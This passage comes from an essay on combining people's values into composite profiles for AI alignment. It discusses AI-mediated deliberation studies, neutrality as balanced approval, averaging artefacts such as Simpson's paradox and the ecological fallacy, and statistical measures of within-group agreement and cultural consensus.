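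Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much influence the minority in each group had. They placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then calculated how much weight the minority's position would need, relative to the majority's, to produce the statement's position. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms. If the majority were at 1 and the minority at −1, these weights would put the statements at 0.42 and 0.28. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, so their influence was proportional to their size in the first drafts and greater than that in the revisions. This method measures only which side a statement leans towards. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the system's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

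Group members moved on average towards the majority view, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, examines what it would take to use the system for public decisions. It points out that a fair voting rule isn't enough, because the predicted rankings could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and the drafts could leave out some views. The original system checked only that no two drafts were exactly the same. Large groups might also end up with short, bland statements.

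They propose working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. Ten clusters of ten tables would then combine these statements, and a final round would combine the clusters. People could inspect the result at every stage, but errors could build up. In the extreme case where each stage adopts the majority's view, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome if there were six of them at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning residents to tables at random would make this very unlikely, and the system looks for compromises instead of taking majority votes, but a small minority at every table could still lose a little more influence at each stage.

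### Agents that deliberate for people

Even with a fast mediator, participants have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on attention as the main limit on AI mediation, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 746 Americans.

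In a system tested by Anthis and colleagues, an AI agent interviews each person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system revises a draft policy after each round. The researchers first had agents write policy statements for simulated people. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in every discussion, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to ask the agents to divide a budget between four priorities instead. It is easier to agree on a sentence that supports both privacy and security than on how much money each should get.

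The researchers compared each person's preferred division of the budget with the group's in 5,947 simulated discussions. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives every priority 25, the two divisions differ over 20 per cent of the budget and the similarity is 80. Agents pulled the result closer to their person's preference when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Speaking later also helped. Influence varied by language model too, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those on Mistral Large the least. These advantages are unrelated to the merits of a view. They also create a new form of strategic reporting, because a person can gain influence by changing the agent's instructions without misstating any preference.

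The 746 participants tried three ways of deciding a budget: discussing it directly with four AI agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire people filled in after each method, but when they rated the three methods side by side, sending an agent closed only about 58 per cent of the gap. People rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves.

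None of the participants deliberated with other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer a discussion among humans when asked to imagine one. They mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

Agents that represent people's views accurately at the start may not respond to arguments as those people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built from the survey records of people who took part in a 2017 deliberation on two South Korean nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that agents agreed with each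 other more than the human groups they were imitating did. The agents in both experiments worked from records rather than interviews with the people they represented, which may have made them less accurate. Still, unanimity among agents is weak evidence that the people they represent would agree.

### What discussion does to moral judgements

People also change their minds in discussion, and not always towards the average of their views. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) reports experiments at two live events with 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10, and said how confident they were. They then discussed each case in groups of three for up to two minutes and recorded a shared rating if they could agree on one.

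The person with the middle rating had the most influence on the shared rating, more than a simple or confidence-weighted average would give them. Groups were more likely to agree when this person was confident and the other two were less so. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators. The researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so another trait of these people might explain their influence.

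The shared rating therefore behaves more like a median than a mean. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their mean is 6.3, but the middle person, at 9, can pull the group towards a more extreme view. The average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of discussions and more moderate in 42.5 per cent. The shifts towards moderation were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for shifts towards the extremes.

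Discussion may also change which considerations count. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had groups of four or five judge dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would benefit more people. Members answered privately, then together, then privately again. The groups accepted breaking the rule more often than their members did on average in private, both before and after the discussion. Combining the private answers would therefore have given a different verdict from the one the same people reached together.

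A group that approves of breaking the rule in these dilemmas might care more about the consequences, care less about the rule, or just be more willing to act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate these explanations. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but they were no less sensitive to moral norms and no less averse to action. So the earlier finding holds up in part, but it is misleading to say that discussion makes people care less about moral rules.

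This shift distorts a composite meant to describe what people already value, so it would be better to collect their judgements before they talk. If the group has to make a decision, though, it may be better to use the judgements its members reach after hearing one another.

### Agreed norms and the drafter's choices

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a philosophical argument for seeking agreement on norms instead of adding up preferences. It argues that adding up preferences overlooks how plural and contested human values are, and confuses what people prefer overall with how they judge something by a particular norm. For example, a patient might want her own doctor to exaggerate a drug's chances of success while believing that doctors shouldn't do this. A sum of preferences would count her wish in favour of a practice she thinks is wrong.

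The paper therefore suggests that AI developers make different systems follow different norms, which people agree on for each use, instead of trying to align one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity. People who disagree about religion might still agree on how a tutoring program should answer a child's questions about it.

Getting everyone to agree is slow and often impossible, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using fewer resources. But the paper assumes that such an agreement aims at mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. Someone then has to decide how much one person's benefit counts against another's, a decision that agreement was supposed to avoid.

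Drafted statements face a similar objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, goal and aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus its aim. A drafter who combines sources in prose still weights them by choosing what to mention first, what to merge and what to leave out.

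For example, Huang and colleagues excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a chatbot that ability, and they based their cut-off on the length of a company's document. In the moral graph, GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants judged. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) looked for such effects on a larger scale, using 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions. It found that summaries by 18 language models consistently under-represented minority positions. A smaller model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, so the finding is more reliable as a general pattern than as a measure of any one system.

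The objection about transparency is correct. Readers can recalculate a mean with different weights, but they can't tell from a drafted statement what a different drafter would have written. This isn't a reason to go back to ratings, though, because whoever writes a questionnaire also makes hidden choices about which values to list. It helps to publish the inputs, as Huang and colleagues did, and to have several people or systems draft independently from the same material.

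### Choosing a text that both sides approve

People can also judge the finished text, whoever drafted it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed that an AI system's answer to a controversial question should have *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides.

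Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a procedure. First discard any text if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. From those that remain, choose the one with the smallest gap between the sides. With four invented texts, it works like this:

| | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Average | Product | Gap |
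| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Text 2 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Text 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Text 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

Both sides approve of Text 4 equally, but both prefer Text 3, so Text 4 drops out. Of the remaining texts, Text 3 has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Text 2 would win if the texts were ranked by average approval or by the product of the two sides' approval, and group-aware consensus ranks statements by the product.

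The procedure can make a poor choice when there are few texts to choose from. If one text has 30 per cent approval on both sides and another has 95 per cent on one side and 29 per cent on the other, it picks the first, although the second has 65 points more approval on one side and only one point less on the other. Stray and colleagues accept that other measures of balance can pick different texts, but found that these measures gave similar results on their data.

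They tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control, with 7,434 participants and 1,600 AI-written answers. Each participant's answer to a standard survey question determined which side they were on. The most successful format gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent, and was less than 10 per cent below their approval of answers that took their own side.

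Equal approval gives a small group as much say as a large one, which suits a source of information that everyone should be able to trust. Someone making a collective decision might instead want to weight each group's approval by its size, and Stray and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to do this. A harder problem is that people can approve of a text without agreeing about values. For example, both sides of a hospital's ethics committee might approve a page that sets out the case for and against telling a patient an unwelcome truth, but a doctor who read it would still not know whether to tell the patient.

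## Averages that describe no source

An *averaging artefact* is a feature of a composite profile that results from combining the sources and that few or none of them share. Majority cycles are one example, and the advantage that reward models give to inoffensive answers is another. Ordinary means, majority votes and pooled percentages produce several more. These artefacts do the most harm when someone reads a composite as a description of its sources, though the same number may be a good compromise between them.

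### The empty middle

If half the sources rate loyalty 1 and half rate it 9, the mean is 5, the same as if every source had rated it 5. The standard deviation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 4 in the first and 0 in the second.

Other averages don't solve this. The midrange is also 5, and at *p* = 1 every figure from 1 to 9 is equally close to the sources. When the camps differ in size, the median equals the larger camp's score, but it can be unstable. With 51 sources at 9 and 49 at 1, the median is 9. If two sources change sides, it drops to 1, while the mean moves only from 5.08 to 4.92.

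Questions that divide a country along ethnic or regional lines can produce this pattern. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49 per cent supported the privileges and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment regardless of race or religion. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. If support is scored as 1 and a preference for equal treatment as 0, the national mean is about 0.5, which looks like ambivalence, though only 3 per cent of respondents took neither side.

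### Lost priorities

In the first section's table, Sources A, B and C each have strong priorities, but their preferences cancel out when averaged, so the composite, (5, 5, 5), has none.

The standard deviation of a mean profile can't be larger than the average of the sources' own standard deviations, and it is usually smaller. Sources H and J, whose ratings of six values were used to compare ways of normalising, have standard deviations of 5 and 3.3, but their mean profile has a standard deviation of only 2. A composite therefore tends to show milder opinions than the people behind it hold, and anyone who compares a single citizen with it may conclude that the citizen is unusually opinionated when everyone else is just as opinionated.

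A May 2026 poll by Gallup and the organisation With Honor shows how averaging can hide opposite priorities in two large groups. More than 3,000 American adults chose the three values they thought the country most needed. *New Poll Reveals Sharp Divide On Patriotism Between Political Parties* (NewsRadio 740 KTRH, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of Republicans and 6 per cent of Democrats chose patriotism. *Aligned, but with whom?* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that 10 per cent of Republicans and 44 per cent of Democrats chose equality. In a group with equal numbers from both parties, 26 per cent would choose patriotism and 27 per cent equality. A combined profile would rank the two values about level, although Republicans chose patriotism more than four times as often as equality and Democrats chose equality more than seven times as often as patriotism.

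Splitting the figures by party doesn't remove the problem entirely. More than half of Republicans left patriotism out of their three choices, so most Republicans' answers don't match the summary "Republicans want more patriotism". Answers also differed by age, with adults over 65 nearly three times as likely as those under 40 to say that the country needed more patriotism.

It is also unclear how far the poll measures what people value. When Koenfucius put the results to the chatbot Claude, it sensibly replied that a Republican who chooses patriotism may think the country has lost it, not that it outranks equality. The parties may also mean different things by the word. In a YouGov survey, half of Republicans but only 11 per cent of Democrats defined patriotism as supporting their country unconditionally. These are reasons for caution about what divides the parties, but they don't make the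 pooled figures of 26 and 27 per cent any more informative.

NewsRadio 740 KTRH reports that 76 per cent of the poll's respondents also believed that Americans share at least one value across party lines, but no majority agreed on which one. Freedom, the most common suggestion, came from only 38 per cent.

A question that lets people approve of everything can hide their priorities before anyone calculates an average. Religion Unplugged's *Family, Faith And Freedom* describes another poll, in which some 2,000 Americans marked which of 23 values they found important and then chose the three most important of those. More than 80 per cent marked respect as important, while only about half marked faith. But in Gallup's *'Family' Top Value for Americans*, faith is among the five values that people most often chose for their top three, and respect is not. A composite would therefore rank respect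 well above faith if it used the first question, but below faith if it used the second.

Both rankings accurately summarise people's answers. The first measures how widely people accept a value, and the second measures how often they put it near the top. Faith ranks higher in the second because the people who care about it feel strongly. Among those who attend religious services every week, 76 per cent put faith in their top three and 65 per cent put family there.

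### The average member who does not exist

A mean profile can be close to most sources on every single value and still resemble none of them as a whole. The classic evidence comes from tailoring. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to look for an average man. He chose ten measurements that matter in designing clothes and counted a man as roughly average on one of them if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean. This covered the middle 25 to 30 per cent of men on most measurements. Then he applied the ten tests one after another:

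| Also roughly average in | Men remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Even the last two men were less average than they seemed. Daniels checked 100 other measurements of one of them and found only 62 in the middle 40 per cent of the population. Of the rest, 29 were lower and 9 were higher.

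Multiplying the shares of men who passed each test makes the result less surprising. If the ten measurements were unrelated, six men would be expected to pass the first five tests and about 0.01 to pass all ten. In fact, 28 men passed the first five, because men who are average in one respect are somewhat more likely to be average in others, but this correlation was far too weak for anyone to pass all ten.

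The same is true of value profiles. If 30 per cent of sources are close to the mean on each value and the values are unrelated, 27 sources in a thousand are close on all values in a list of three, but only about six in a million are close on all values in a list of ten. Adding values therefore makes the composite more detailed but less likely to match any one source.

Fewer members count as average under a stricter definition. If "average" covered the middle half of the sources on each value, about one source in a thousand would qualify on all ten, even if the values were unrelated. The same proportion of Daniels's men would be about four. Daniels's count rules out treating the mean as a typical individual, for instance by describing "the average European" with ten priorities and expecting to meet people who fit that description.

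Daniels objected to designing for the average man on practical grounds. A doorway built for a man of average height would force about half the men to stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95 per cent of them through upright. He accepted summaries of the data but objected to using the mean where the design called for a high quantile or a range.

### One answer for a divided group

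Majority voting keeps only the winning answer, whereas a mean blends all the sources' answers. A narrow win in a vote therefore looks the same as unanimity.

This happens routinely in the data used to train software that detects hate speech. In HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts, three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and developers usually train on the majority label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed posts in a separate test set, every annotator chose either hate speech or offensive, but they did not all choose the same label. That share would have been about a third if the disputes had been spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, so disagreement between these two labels was somewhat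 more common than an even spread would produce.

Disagreement there could come from different views about where hatred begins, or from careless reading. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps distinguish the two. When two annotators gave such a post different labels, the words they highlighted overlapped by more than half in 58.2 per cent of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests they noticed the same things and judged them differently. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't rule out noise.

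They then trained a language model on the majority labels. It matched the label on about 80 per cent of the posts that annotators had agreed on and 58 per cent of the disputed ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because on a post that annotators split two to one, an annotator picked at random would match the majority label only 67 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that the model's confidence averaged 0.71 when it contradicted the majority label on posts at the hate–offensive boundary. A version that learned each annotator's labelling separately averaged 0.50 on such errors, which better reflects a disputed case, but it matched fewer of the disputed labels overall. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of on the majority label, didn't make the model significantly more accurate either.

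Using more annotators per post would make the majority label more likely to match what most people think, but it would also remove more of the minority view from the labels. Suppose 60 per cent of people would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40 per cent would call it offensive. With three annotators per post, the majority label would be "hateful" for about 65 per cent of such posts. With 101 annotators, the figure would rise to about 98 per cent, and a model's training labels would contain almost no evidence that 40 per cent of people disagree.

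Picking a single winner can also exclude answers that most people accept. For example, there are two reasonable answers to when Malaysia became independent: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The mean, 1960, matches neither. Chua and colleagues tested how common such cases are by asking 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

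Counting only the most accepted answer to each prompt gives a very different picture from counting every answer that a majority accepted:

| | Prompts on which it is the single winner | Prompts on which a majority accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 57 | 79 |
| Answer B | 36 | 80 |
| Answer C | 14 | 73 |

A seems to dominate in the first column, although participants accepted B slightly more often overall, 220 times to 212. With only three judgements per answer, ties were probably common, and Chua and colleagues allow any rule for breaking them. If ties went to whichever answer came first in the list, much of A's lead would come from the order of the list rather than from participants' judgements.

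Chua and colleagues take the results as evidence that several answers can be valid from different cultural or historical points of view. The figure of 79 per cent isn't enough to show this on its own. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 per cent. If each participant had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Fairly lenient judges would therefore produce a similar figure whatever their reasons. Participants' written explanations are better evidence of distinct points of view, and some include coherent local or practical grounds for the answers that lost. Whatever the judges' reasons, a developer who keeps only the winner discards, on most prompts, another answer that most of the judges found acceptable.

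### Reversal by pooling

An average can even reverse an order that every group agrees on. Suppose two groups rate honesty and loyalty, but not everyone rates both:

| | Honesty | Loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 8 (10 raters) | 7 (90 raters) |
| Group B | 4 (90 raters) | 3 (10 raters) |
| All ratings pooled | 4.4 | 6.6 |

Group A rates honesty 8 and loyalty 7 on average, and Group B rates them 4 and 3, so both groups put honesty one point ahead. Yet the pooled mean is (10 × 8 + 90 × 4)/100 = 4.4 for honesty and (90 × 7 + 10 × 3)/100 = 6.6 for loyalty. Group A, which gives higher ratings to everything, supplied 90 of the 100 loyalty ratings, while Group B supplied 90 of the 100 honesty ratings, so the gap between the pooled means mainly reflects how high each group's ratings are overall.

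Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. In the best-known real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, the university admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Individual departments showed no general pattern of favouring men, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

The reversal can occur only if a group's share of the mean differs between the two values. If everyone rates both values, each group has the same share in both means, and the pooled gap is an average of the groups' gaps. If each group's gap is one point, the pooled gap is also one point, whatever the groups' sizes. For example, weighting the groups in the table equally gives means of 6 for honesty and 5 for loyalty.

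Surveys that assign questions to people at random are therefore fairly safe. The risk is greater on platforms where people choose what to rate. It is also greater with texts, since a military code may discuss loyalty at length and leave out values that a code for accountants covers in detail. Even the group means may be wrong in these cases. If the ten people in Group A who rated honesty did so because they care about it unusually strongly, 8 is too high for the whole group, and neither the pooled order nor the groups' order is reliable.

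### Relations between countries and between persons

A further mistake arises when someone compares several averages and draws conclusions about individuals. Suppose three people in each of three countries rate security and freedom:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Country mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country U | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Country V | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | (7, 5) | (6, 6) |
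| Country W | (8, 10) | (9, 9) | (10, 8) | (9, 9) |

The countries that value security more also value freedom more, but within every country, the people who value security more value freedom less. It would be an *ecological fallacy* to conclude from the country means that people who value security more also value freedom more. This is the error of assuming that a relation between groups also holds between their members. The relation between these countries might only reflect a tendency in some of them to rate everything higher. If we centre each person's ratings, all three countries have a mean of (0, 0) and the relation disappears.

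The sociologist William S. Robinson made the problem famous in 1950 with figures from the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where native-born residents were more literate.

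The same difference arises in research on national values, so Schwartz uses one set of dimensions to compare cultures and another to compare people. In countries where people on average rate authority as important, they also tend to rate being humble as important, and he treats both as signs of a hierarchical culture. But a society can value both commanding and deferring without many of its members wanting to do both. His theory of personal values therefore places authority under power and being humble under tradition.

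Country-level and individual-level patterns don't always differ so much. When Ronald Fischer and colleagues, including Schwartz, compared them in 2010, they found that values were related in largely similar ways at both levels. The country-level pattern is therefore a reasonable first guess about individuals, to be checked against individual data where they exist.

Even a correct national mean is a weak guide to any one citizen's values. Fischer and Schwartz reported in 2011 that people's value priorities vary much more within countries than between them. But knowing one thing about a person doesn't make up for ignoring their country. In the 34-country data, religious Danes are more accepting of divorce than non-religious Georgians, so a prediction based on religion alone would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

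### When a compromise that nobody holds is wanted

Averaging can still be reasonable when the result matches no source's view. If half of a committee's members propose a grant of £1 million and half propose £9 million, the committee can award £5 million. Nobody proposed that amount, but every member may prefer it to losing outright.

The mean is especially suitable when the thing to be decided can be divided. Sources R, S and T each split 100 points between honesty, loyalty and fairness, and their mean was about (40, 27, 33). If the points were money for three programmes and each source spent a third of the budget according to its own priorities, the whole budget would be divided in those proportions. No source holds the mean profile, but each gets what it asked for with its own share. When the aim is to estimate something, matching a source is no advantage. Almost nobody guessed the ox's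 exact weight, but the mean of the guesses matched it.

Like the choice of *p*, the case for the middle depends on how people's losses grow with distance. With half the sources at 1 and half at 9, a composite of 5 is 4 points from everyone, while a composite of 9 is 0 points from half of them and 8 from the other half. The average loss for three possible relations between distance and loss is:

| Loss grows with | Composite of 5 | Composite of 9 |
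| --- | --- | --- |
| The square of the distance | 16 | 32 |
| The distance | 4 | 4 |
| The square root of the distance | 2 | 1.4 |

The middle does worse only in the last row. There, the first step away from a person's view causes most of the harm, and the middle is at least one step away from everyone's view.

Values that people hold sacred may well work in this last way. The Koenfucius post refers to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on *taboo trade-offs*, exchanges that people find offensive even to consider. Someone who holds patriotism sacred may feel betrayed by a deal that trades some of it for progress on fairness, however generous the terms. Average satisfaction could then be higher if one side won or the two sides took turns, although the losing side might reasonably call that unfair.

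An average also needs to correspond to a definite position. If half a hospital's doctors think they should always tell patients a fatal diagnosis and half think they never should, a mean of 5 out of 10 could stand for telling every second patient, telling every patient half the truth, or asking each one what they want to know. The mean doesn't distinguish between these policies, even though many doctors on both sides might accept asking and hardly any would accept telling every second patient.

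## Testing for shared values and reporting several profiles

We can compute a mean profile for any group, even if its members have nothing in common. Before publishing it, we can test how closely the members agree. Organisational researchers have the same problem when they average employees' answers into a team score, and many of the standard measures of agreement come from their field.

### Measuring agreement

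The best-known measure is the *within-group agreement index*, often written r_wg. For a single question, it is

agreement = 1 − (variance of the sources' ratings / variance of random answers)

"Random" usually means that every option is equally likely. On a scale with *A* options, such answers have a variance of (*A*² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. The mean is 3 in all of these cases:

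| Ratings of 100 sources | Variance | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 at 2, 50 at 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 at each of the five ratings | 2 | 0 |
| 50 at 1, 50 at 5 | 4 | −1 |

The psychologists who introduced the index treated negative values as sampling error and advised replacing them with 0. O'Neill (2017) explains in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* that this discards useful information, because a negative value indicates that the ratings cluster near both ends of the scale. The ratings can also form two camps when the index is positive. The index is about 0.5 for the camps at 2 and 4, but it would be the same if 75 sources chose 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, so it is worth looking at the ratings themselves.

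The result also depends on what counts as a random answer. People tend to call most values important, even those they have hardly thought about. Suppose that people answering without thought would choose 4 half the time, and 3 and 5 a quarter of the time each, which gives a variance of 0.5. If the sources' ratings have the same variance, the usual index is 0.75, but the index using this baseline is 0. *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, a technical report that sets out the method, includes corrections of this kind. They are hard to use because researchers have to know how people would answer without thought, and most assume an even spread.

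Ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary, which pushes the index up. If 97 of 100 sources rate honesty 5 and the other three rate it 1, the index is 0.77. One alternative compares the variance with the largest variance possible for the same mean. It gives −1 here, because ratings with a mean of 4.88 could not be more spread out. That makes three dissenters look like a deep division, so the usual index describes this group better, provided the dissent is also reported.

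Sources can be consistent without agreeing. Source D rated honesty, loyalty and fairness 9, 8 and 7, while Source E rated them 4, 3 and 2. They are perfectly consistent, because both put the values in the same order with the same gaps, but they give no value the same rating. On the scale from 0 to 10, the agreement index for each value is about 0.38, and centring the ratings raises it to 1. Anyone testing for shared priorities should therefore decide whether to centre the ratings before measuring agreement.

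### Comparing agreement within and between groups

The agreement index covers one group at a time. An *intraclass correlation* compares several groups, and its basic version, ICC(1), estimates the share of total variance that lies between them. Countries U, V and W have three members each, and their security ratings cluster around means of 3, 6 and 9, which gives an ICC(1) of about 0.90. Nearly all the variation is between countries, so one profile per country describes people far better than a single profile for all three countries.

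A second version, ICC(2), estimates how reliable the group means are. For groups of *k* people,

ICC(2) = *k* × ICC(1) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC(1))

*Research data sharing in the Australian national science agency* reports ICC(1) and ICC(2) for a survey of 354 researchers. For the intention to share data, ICC(1) was 0.19 across organisational units and ICC(2) was 0.76, which implies about 14 people per unit. The unit means were fairly reliable, but roughly four-fifths of the variance was between colleagues in the same unit, so even a reliable mean can be a poor guide to any one member.

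High agreement within groups combined with a low ICC(1) means that the groups differ little from one another. If nearly everyone in a population values honesty, for example, people assigned to groups at random will also agree about it. Separate group profiles then add nothing, and one profile for the whole population may be enough.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly accept a group mean if the agreement index is at least 0.70. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) traces this cut-off to a telephone call in February 1987, which a 1990 article cites as a personal communication, and to a 1988 book chapter that Lance and colleagues never found anyone citing. The 1984 paper that researchers usually cite for the index doesn't mention a cut-off, though 12 articles published between 2000 and 2004 credited it with one.

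The 0.70 rule for agreement probably came from a confusion with reliability, which concerns consistency. The psychometrician Jum Nunnally wrote that a reliability of 0.70 would do in the early stages of research, and recommended 0.80 for basic research and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. Researchers wrongly believed that he had set 0.70 as the standard for a reliable test. Lance and colleagues call the rule for agreement arbitrary.

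The rule is especially misleading when the index covers several questions. If the average variance is 1.5 on a five-point scale, the index is 0.25 for one question. The usual formula for several questions raises it to 0.40 for two and 0.77 for ten, although people disagree just as much about each question. The Australian survey used this formula, so its index of 0.76 for the intention to share data is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The researchers also found more agreement than in simulated random answers, but people can easily agree more than chance would produce and still disagree a good deal.

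*The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* describes graded bands instead, from "lack of agreement" (up to 0.30) to "very strong agreement" (above 0.90). These avoid a single cutoff, but their boundaries are also conventions. The average distance from the mean, in points on the scale, is easier to interpret. For the camps at 2 and 4, it is one point, and users of the composite can judge whether a point matters for their decision.

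### Cultural consensus theory

The methods so far test each value separately. *Cultural consensus theory*, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, uses the whole pattern of answers. It estimates, without an answer key, both a community's shared answers and how well each person, or *informant*, knows them. The informants must answer independently, the questions must concern one topic, and there must be a single set of shared answers.

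The method starts by comparing every pair of informants. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions about what their community expects of a good neighbour. Two people who guess will agree half the time, so the correction for chance doubles the share of matching answers and subtracts 1:

| Informants | Same answer | Corrected agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 63.5% | 0.27 |
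| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For ratings or rankings, researchers use ordinary correlations instead.

Researchers next check whether one pattern accounts for most of the agreement, which requires more than three informants. They run a factor analysis that treats people, rather than questions, as the variables. Each factor is a pattern of answers, and its *eigenvalue* measures how much of the agreement it explains. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and every informant should be positively related to the first factor. Sources A, B and C from the first section would clearly fail, because each pair of their profiles has a correlation of −0.5.

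A divided group can also pass the three-to-one rule. Suppose a group has two camps of ten people each, with correlations of 0.6 within each camp and 0.35 between them. The eigenvalues are 9.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 3.8. Later work on the theory suggests a higher ratio, perhaps five to one, which this group would fail. Another common rule in factor analysis counts every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but it tends to find too many factors. Lance and colleagues recommend *parallel analysis*, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size.

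If one pattern dominates, the model can estimate each informant's *competence*, the probability that they know an answer, from the agreement between informants. It assumes that informants guess when they don't know, so the corrected agreement of two informants is the product of their competences. For Informant 1, competence squared is 0.72 × 0.27/0.24 = 0.81, so their competence is 0.9. The other two have competences of 0.8 and 0.3.

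The last step is to estimate the answers. Since half of all guesses are right, the three informants answer correctly 95, 90 and 65 per cent of the time. If Informant 1 says yes and the other two say no, the odds are 19 for yes against 9 × 1.86, or about 16.7, for no. Informant 1's answer narrowly outweighs the other two, so the estimated answer is yes, with a probability of 53 per cent.

Even when the average correlation between informants is 0.25, the method needs only about 30 of them for their combined answers to correlate 0.95 with the shared ones.

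"Competence" here means knowing what the community believes. In a town where almost everyone accepts slavery, an abolitionist who answers from her own convictions gets a low competence score, and the method reduces her influence. This is appropriate for describing the town's values but would be perverse for estimating what is right. Agreement can also come from copying, as with professional codes based on the same original, or from a shared habit of rating everything high. None of these tests can show whether a shared judgement is correct.

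### Reporting a group that disagrees

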